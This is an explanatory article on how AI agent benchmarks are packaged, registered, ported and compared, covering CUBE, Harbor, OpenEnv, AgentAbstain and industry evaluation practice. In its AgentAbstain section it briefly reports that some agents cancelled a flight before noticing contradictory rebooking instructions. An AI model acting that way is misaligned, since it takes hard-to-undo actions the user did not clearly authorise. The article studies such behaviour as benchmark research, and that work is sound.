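With a shared interface, five benchmarks and three agents need 8 pieces of code instead of 15, and a sixth benchmark adds one piece instead of three. A researcher who tests only one agent and writes every wrapper alone needs one more piece of code than without the interface. That researcher saves work only by using wrappers that other people have written.

The formula also counts only code. The pieces still form $N \times M$ pairs, any of which can work poorly, so anyone who publishes a pair's score has to check that pair. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 5.5 points when Z.ai adapted the Terminal-Bench environments to one scaffold.

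The interface can be very small. Roitman describes four main operations in OpenEnv, a framework from Meta and Hugging Face. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the first observation. "Step" carries out one action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode has ended. "State" returns details such as the number of steps so far, and "close" shuts everything down. The design follows Gym, an older interface for reinforcement learning. The airline test would fit it easily, with each tool call or message as one step.

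### What CUBE standardises

Some environments don't fit as easily because they share servers between tasks or let the agent do several things at once. In March 2026, Lacoste and colleagues proposed CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments) to cover these as well. CUBE has four layers and combines Gym with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to find and call tools.

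At the task layer, the agent requests a list of tools and calls them through MCP, while the harness resets the task, gets its score and closes it. Gym's step function makes the agent wait for one action to finish before starting another, but MCP lets it read a file while a three-second web search is still running. GAIA2 needs this because its agents have to manage several slow operations at once.

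CUBE also requires designers to supply default tools. WebArena leaves the choice of browser tools to the tester, so without defaults it wouldn't work straight after installation. Researchers can change a setting to replace the defaults and compare tools. Designers can also attach privileged information, such as the correct answer or the verifier's code, to help a language model diagnose failures. The step operation can return this information along with the agent's next observation, so a harness that doesn't remove it could leak the answers to the agent.

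The benchmark layer lists the tasks, starts them and manages whatever they share, such as WebArena's websites. One server can run dozens of tasks, each with its own address and state. The call that starts a task accepts a random seed, which designers have to support if tasks or starting states are random. The seed fixes the start of the episode, but whether it fixes anything later depends on how the designers use it. In the airline test, the seed could select the same customer and database every time, but the customer's replies could still vary.

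At the package layer, designers declare what the benchmark needs, such as a container or a virtual machine, and the tester chooses where to run it. The tester can move it from a laptop to a cloud provider by changing one configuration object. Every package must also contain a few debug tasks and a scripted agent that solves them. For the airline test, the script would look up the reservation, search for flights and make the booking call, and the check would pass if the reward was 1.

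The scripted agent needs no language model, so developers can run it cheaply after every change. A successful run shows that the environment starts, the tools work and the verifier accepts one correct solution. It does not show whether the verifier also accepts wrong work, which was one of the most common faults in the audits.

Stress tests also check that resetting a task twice has the same effect as resetting it once, that tasks running at the same time don't affect each other, and that the benchmark stays within its declared limits on memory and other resources. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists state isolation and time-invariance among the main engineering problems for agent benchmarks. The stress tests deal with isolation, but they can't show whether an environment that depends on outside services will behave the same way next year.

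### What the registry records

CUBE's last layer is a public registry, which holds no benchmark code or data and points to packages that people can install. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research organisations, runs it. Its list of fields has changed since the March proposal, as the template in the AI Alliance's *CUBE Registry* shows:

| Information | Fields in March 2026 | Fields in the later template |
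|---|---|---|
| Identity | name, version, authors, paper, package | the same, plus a description and tags |
| Licence | licence for the tasks, copyright notice | separate licences for wrapper and tasks, notices |
| Hosting | runtime: container, virtual machine or live internet | required resources, supported providers |
| Hardware | memory, graphics processor, disk space | part of the required resources |
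| Size | number of tasks | number of tasks |
| Running tasks in parallel | – | mode, maximum number at once |
| Checks passed | compliance badges | status, debug tasks, stress-test results |
| Type of action | – | action space |
| Overlapping actions | – | yes or no |
| Several agents | – | yes or no |
| Loop type | – | – |
| Observability | – | – |
| Determinism | – | – |

These fields help a tester decide whether a benchmark will run on a particular machine, but are much less useful for deciding how many runs it needs. A tester could learn from an entry for the airline test that it has 50 tasks and what hardware it needs, but not that a language model plays the customer or that its answers vary. The later template also drops the runtime field, whose "live" value was the only standard warning that an environment includes the open internet.

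Some fields that the registry's software is meant to fill in automatically are also empty. The entry for *WebArena Verified*, by Gontier, Younis and colleagues, lists no required resources. The tester has to run containers for six cloned web platforms, but this requirement appears only in the description and a legal notice. The entry allows four tasks to run at once, and some tasks change data on the sites, so the stress test for isolation, which hasn't run yet, would be especially valuable here.

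Entries also don't have to pass an execution test before they join the registry. An automated check installs the package and inspects its interface, and a language model reviews the entry. A run of the debug task is only advisory, because most real benchmarks need more computing power than the free test machines have. The full stress test runs after the entry is public. It hadn't run for any of six registered benchmarks: WebArena Verified, OSWorld (by Sareen, Jaiswal and Lacoste), Terminal-Bench 2 (by Lacoste), MiniWob++ (by Younis, Jaiswal and Gontier), and SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Live (both by the AI Alliance). Four of them still had the status "degraded", which the registry's rules reserve for benchmarks that failed the stress test.

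Other catalogues record less. Harbor's *Registry* gives a name, version, description, number of tasks and the command that runs them. In Hugging Face's *Environments*, the catalogue for OpenEnv, attributes appear only in free-text descriptions. Of 35 selected environments, two mention partial observability in their descriptions. One is the game Snake, and the other is a web search environment whose description mentions "configurable grids", evidently because somebody copied the entry for Snake.

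### What each platform can carry

The most detailed comparison of platforms is by Lacoste and colleagues (March 2026), who have an interest in showing what the others lack. The table combines it with later information about particular environments, and a dash means the comparison doesn't cover the point.

| Platform | Servers shared by tasks | Virtual-machine snapshots | Overlapping actions | Several agents |
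|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | starts and manages them | yes, in OSWorld | part of the interface | part of the interface |
| Harbor | no management | no OSWorld in the March catalogue | a port of GAIA2, with faults | simulated customers in *tau3-bench* |
| OpenEnv | the tester starts them | no management | – | games from the OpenSpiel collection |
| NeMo Gym | separate servers for environment resources | – | – | – |
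| AgentBeats | – | – | – | a judge agent tests other agents |

Exgentic doesn't fit the table well. It translates between agents and benchmarks without changing either, so what it can support depends largely on the benchmark and the translation. It also aims for the $N + M$ saving, but doesn't ask designers of new benchmarks to adopt an interface.

Documentation for these platforms often uses "asynchronous" in two senses. It can mean running many episodes in parallel for speed, and NVIDIA's NeMo Gym can run thousands this way. It can also mean allowing actions to overlap within one episode, which an environment like GAIA2 needs. A harness can support parallel episodes without supporting overlapping actions.

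CUBE's support for overlapping actions and several agents is also still mostly unproven. The entries for OSWorld, WebArena Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 and MiniWob++ all have the flags for both features switched off. A benchmark that switched them on, such as GAIA2, would test the design better than another set of single-agent tasks.

Harbor has grown fastest. It had at least 46 adapters in the March comparison, and Shi and colleagues counted more than 80 in May. NVIDIA released version 0.4.0 of NeMo Gym in July, describing it as in early development, and the documentation now goes up to version 0.7.0. NVIDIA has deprecated a container download of NeMo Gym, but the later versions suggest that it has not deprecated the project itself. OpenEnv's technical committee includes NVIDIA, Hugging Face and Prime Intellect. AgentBeats had the largest catalogue of the five in March, with more than 250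 benchmarks, including ordinary question sets.

CUBE is much smaller. It began with nine wrapped benchmarks, and the AI Alliance's undated announcement, *CUBE wrapping benchmarks once unlocking agentic AI for everyone*, mentions ten, with connections to the main platforms still in development. In June 2026, PyPI, the public index of Python packages, held 12 CUBE packages, four of them benchmarks. The standard was a release candidate, and the AI Alliance's *Common Unified Benchmark Environments* page warned that interfaces might change. The registry's journal has two submitted results for Terminal-Bench 2 and none for OSWorld, WebArena Verified or the two SWE-bench entries. People may be using CUBE without submitting results, but these figures are little evidence of the critical mass that Lacoste and colleagues had hoped for by the end of 2026.

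### Whether the field needs another standard

Lacoste and colleagues discuss several alternatives to their proposal, including letting the platforms compete until testers settle on the best. They reply that the platforms would compete on catalogue size instead of features, and that each research area would end up with its own winner.

Harbor's growth somewhat supports the case for competition, since it added more than 30 benchmarks in about two months without a new standard. But Harbor starts a separate container for each task, and its March catalogue lacked WebArena and OSWorld. That fits the prediction that a platform will do best in the area it came from. New platforms are still appearing, such as *CUA-Lite* (2026), which brings together 12 benchmarks for agents that operate computers and phones, and runs most of them on their original software.

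Another option is to write converters between the existing formats. Lacoste and colleagues object that somebody would still have to write $N \times M$ translations, which is true if every benchmark has its own format. If the converters work between platforms instead, five platforms need at most $5 \times 4 = 20$ one-way converters, however many benchmarks they hold. NeMo Gym can already use environments from Harbor and OpenEnv.

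Their complaint about maintenance is stronger. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.6 of its NeMo Fabric software works with Harbor 0.24, while the matching component in Harbor 0.25 is built for NeMo Fabric 0.5. A tester who installs the newest version of both gets a mismatch. A converter also can't supply information that the original format didn't record, such as how to restart a server that several tasks share. CUBE would reduce both problems only if its own interface stopped changing, which it hasn't yet.

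The remaining alternative is to keep a small set of good benchmarks and ignore the rest. The best evidence for this comes from Shi and colleagues, who spent more than \$300,000 running eight models, each with two scaffolds, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for most of the variation in scores, with some agents better at nearly everything. They picked 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Ranking the agents on three representative tasks from a benchmark gave an average correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from the whole benchmark.

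However, by the formula used earlier for substitute environments, a correlation of 0.7 means that only about 75% of pairs of agents are in the same order. The models were also easy to rank because they ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Three tasks worked much less well for the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym (0.75) than for WideSearch (0.99), because CyberGym's tasks are more varied.

The same team built a small set called Harbor-Index. They started with the 1,311 tasks that three leading models solved in at most a third of their attempts, and a language model cut these to 307 by checking quality. Human reviewers then chose 100, repaired some and dropped others, leaving 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks. One pass through the set costs between \$4 and \$293, depending on the agent. About a third of the hardest candidates that people reviewed were broken, so much of the curation consisted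 of checking that tasks worked.

Lacoste and colleagues argue that small sets go stale and that developers fit their agents to them. Harbor-Index suggests that curators are also limited to benchmarks that somebody has already ported. If nobody repairs faulty ports like the one for GAIA2, a curated set can lose nearly all its environments of one kind, and its users may conclude that this kind isn't important. Curation therefore works best on top of a shared interface, though not necessarily CUBE.

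### Whether a ported environment is the same test

A port that passes a parity experiment with one agent may still give different scores with another, and some ports change an attribute on purpose. *WebHarbor* (2026) replaces live websites with copies that a tester controls. In five months, 57 contributors built 153 copies. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on the copies than on the live WebVoyager benchmark, a difference *WebHarbor* attributes to less drift and fewer blocked pages. The agents ranked in the same order on both.

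Four agents can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would rank them identically about 4% of the time. The agents also ranged from small open models to GPT-5.1. The copies are probably good enough to separate a weak web agent from a strong one, but a score on them isn't equivalent to one on the original WebVoyager. *CUA-Lite* runs WebVoyager on these copies, so its results will probably differ from older ones by several points because of the environment alone.

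Two tests with the same name can also differ. Epoch AI's version of *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the original 500 tasks, which can change a score by at most 3.2 points. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI moved to version 2.0.0 of its own set-up and reran key models.

Even in an identical environment, the choice of scaffold can greatly change how many tokens a test uses while hardly affecting the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing that was the same for both models. OpenCode, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out. With only 50 tasks, 8 points is four tasks, so the experiment could easily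 have missed real differences of a few points in success rate, but the difference in token use is much too large to attribute to the small sample.

Testing every model with the same scaffold may favor some models over others. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran all models in Harbor with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a terminal. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks with its maker's scaffold and 19.5% with Terminus-2. Kimi K2.6 solved 8.5% with Terminus-2 and 6.1% with Claude Code, and the Terminus-2 run cost \$33 instead of \$191. These are single runs on 82 tasks, so the small differences may be luck. Part of the cost difference may also come from how the service that supplied Kimi handled repeated text.

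### Forty-two environments, 526 tasks

Designers can reuse an environment by writing many tasks for it instead of moving it to a new harness. *AgentAbstain*, from July 2026, has 42 environments and 526 tasks, about 12.5 per environment. The tasks come in 263 pairs. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user wants. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the state or the tools, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. In one pair, for instance, a document's own records give its version as 2024 but a separate registry gives 2025, so the agent shouldn't treat the document as the approved version.

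Software built the environments and tasks without human editing. It took instructions from eight existing agent benchmarks, grouped them by the abilities they required and matched each one with the smallest set of environments that could support it. A coding agent then wrote the environments. Automated checks confirmed that the code loaded, every tool responded and an example state was unchanged after being saved and reloaded.

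For each task that the agent should carry out, the software also planned a sequence of tool calls and ran it in the environment. If the calls failed, it discarded the task and its calls. One successful run is enough for this check because the tools are deterministic, so the same calls will work every time. In a random environment, the check would need many runs, and the calls might still fail on the next one.

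The replay covers only half of each pair. For the other half, the designers used language models to look for reasons the agent should act after all. Three people rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed. That is encouraging, but it is a weaker check on the verifier than the deliberate near-misses in Zhang and colleagues' audit. Because tasks share environments, a broken tool in one of the 42 could also spoil a dozen tasks.

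Even the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both halves correctly in only 59.5% of the benchmark's pairs, while random choices would succeed in at most 25%. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Each model attempted each task once, so the standard error of the best score is about 3 percentage points, or more if pairs that share an environment tend to succeed or fail together. One of the verifier's two parts is a language model, so a deterministic environment doesn't make the scoring deterministic.

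Reuse here is limited because none of the environments contains a second party who can answer questions. The tasks therefore measure whether the agent asks, but not whether it handles the answer well.

### How companies test the agents they deploy

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most companies don't use shared environments. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or on trial, for 30 to 90 minutes each. At least three researchers independently coded the notes from each interview and settled disagreements by discussion. The study also included a 47-question survey, which received 306 valid responses. The main results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or pilot use.

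Pan and colleagues report that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks, relying instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent. If the figure comes from the interviews, it represents 15 of 20 teams, a sample so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. In the survey, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

The teams said they avoided benchmarks because few suitable ones existed and new ones were difficult to create. The deployed agents covered 26 fields. One helped clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and another helped software engineers sort incidents. A good test for the clinicians' agent would need the insurers' rules, realistic patient records and an expert's judgement of the results, and hardly any of that would help test the engineers' agent. Some companies also face rules against sharing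 sensitive data.

A custom test may not last even within one company, because prompts, scaffolds and evaluations can come to depend on how a particular model behaves. One team kept running an old model beside the new one because upgrades broke its workflow. A custom environment's content may also keep it from transferring to another company. Designers can't do much about that, but they can design the environment to depend less on a particular model.

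The survey also suggests which attributes a realistic test would have. About 93% of the deployed agents served people rather than other software, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. For 66% of the agents, users could wait minutes or longer for a response. The airline test, with its customer and its limit of 30 actions, resembles these conditions more closely than a software task in which the agent works alone for hours. Because many users can wait, a tight time limit would often measure something the company doesn't care about.

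These percentages describe one group at one time. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and events, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and agents have improved a great deal since 2025. The researchers present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Even a good shared benchmark wouldn't replace the companies' own tests. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the views of more than 40 experts who discussed the problem at a workshop in October 2025. The experts concluded that general benchmarks miss much of what matters in a given setting, that agents need trials under realistic conditions and monitoring after release, and that simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones. They also warned that such evaluations are expensive. A/B tests with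 real customers avoid the need for simulated people, but teams can't return those customers to their starting state and run the same test on a later agent.

Official guidance so far concentrates on automated benchmarks. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies to agents as well as language models, and its practices are voluntary.

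Comments on this first draft closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST's notice gives no date for a final version. CAISI plans separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, which could cover the expert reviews and user trials that most of the surveyed teams rely on. It also asked which terms the glossary should define for the whole field. "Harness" would be a good candidate because it has two meanings.
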